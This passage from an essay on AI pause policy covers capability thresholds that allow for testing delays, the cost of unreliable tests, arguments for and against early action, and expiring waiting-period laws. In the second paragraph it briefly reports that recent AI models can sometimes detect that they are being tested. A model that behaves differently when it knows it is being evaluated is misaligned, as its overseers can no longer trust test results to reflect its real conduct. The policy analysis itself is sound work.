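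The threshold also has to allow for the time between testing and acting. If a capability doubles every four months, and it takes six months to run a test, confirm the result and stop the work, the capability will grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in that time. The threshold should then be about a third of the level that people consider dangerous.

A test can also miss the danger. Suppose the test in the earlier example does so half the time, and that a miss leads to the same loss as carrying on. The triggered pause's expected loss in the fast future then rises from 50 to 75 and its regret from 10 to 35, which makes it worse than pausing now. Analysts should therefore measure a test's reliability before making a commitment that depends on it. Recent AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so a test may be less reliable than it appears.

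### Acting before the evidence is complete

People who want to act early argue that waiting for good evidence of a fast-moving danger means waiting too long. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain that they had to publish an early update to the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries support, because yearly reports could not keep up. The AI Futures Project likewise argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that governments cannot put off preparing for risks that are not yet immediate.

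Delay also does harm that is easy to overlook. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI does speed up medicine, some people will die because of a long pause, although nobody will be able to say who they were.

A badly designed pause might increase the danger. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reviews the debate that followed a 2023 open letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. Critics said that chips would keep improving during the pause, so progress would come in one large jump when it ended, and that the most careful companies would lose ground to the rest. *We're not ready* adds that campaigners who ask for a full pause may get a partial one that covers only some countries.

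Anthropic's delay could produce a small jump of this kind. If research continues while pretraining is on hold, the next model will improve on the last one by slightly more than usual, and its testers will have more to discover at once. This is a reason to use the time to improve the tests as well as security.

The evidence required for a measure should depend on how much of a burden it imposes and whether people can undo it. Requiring companies to report accidents imposes little burden, and a legislature can repeal the rule if AI turns out to be harmless. A pause of several years needs much stronger evidence. But evidence showing which camp is right may come too late, because a rapid acceleration could be over before productivity figures gave a clear answer. Records of how much AI speeds up research inside the companies would show this sooner, so a government that can't yet justify a pause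 should start by requiring companies to give those records to auditors.

The recombinant DNA rules suggest a way to limit the harm from acting too early. Officials relaxed those rules as experience accumulated, and a law on AI waiting periods could make similar relaxation more likely by expiring after two years unless legislators renewed it. However, a fixed expiry date might lead companies to expect only one test, which would be easier to prepare for, so evaluators would have to keep testing after the law lapsed.
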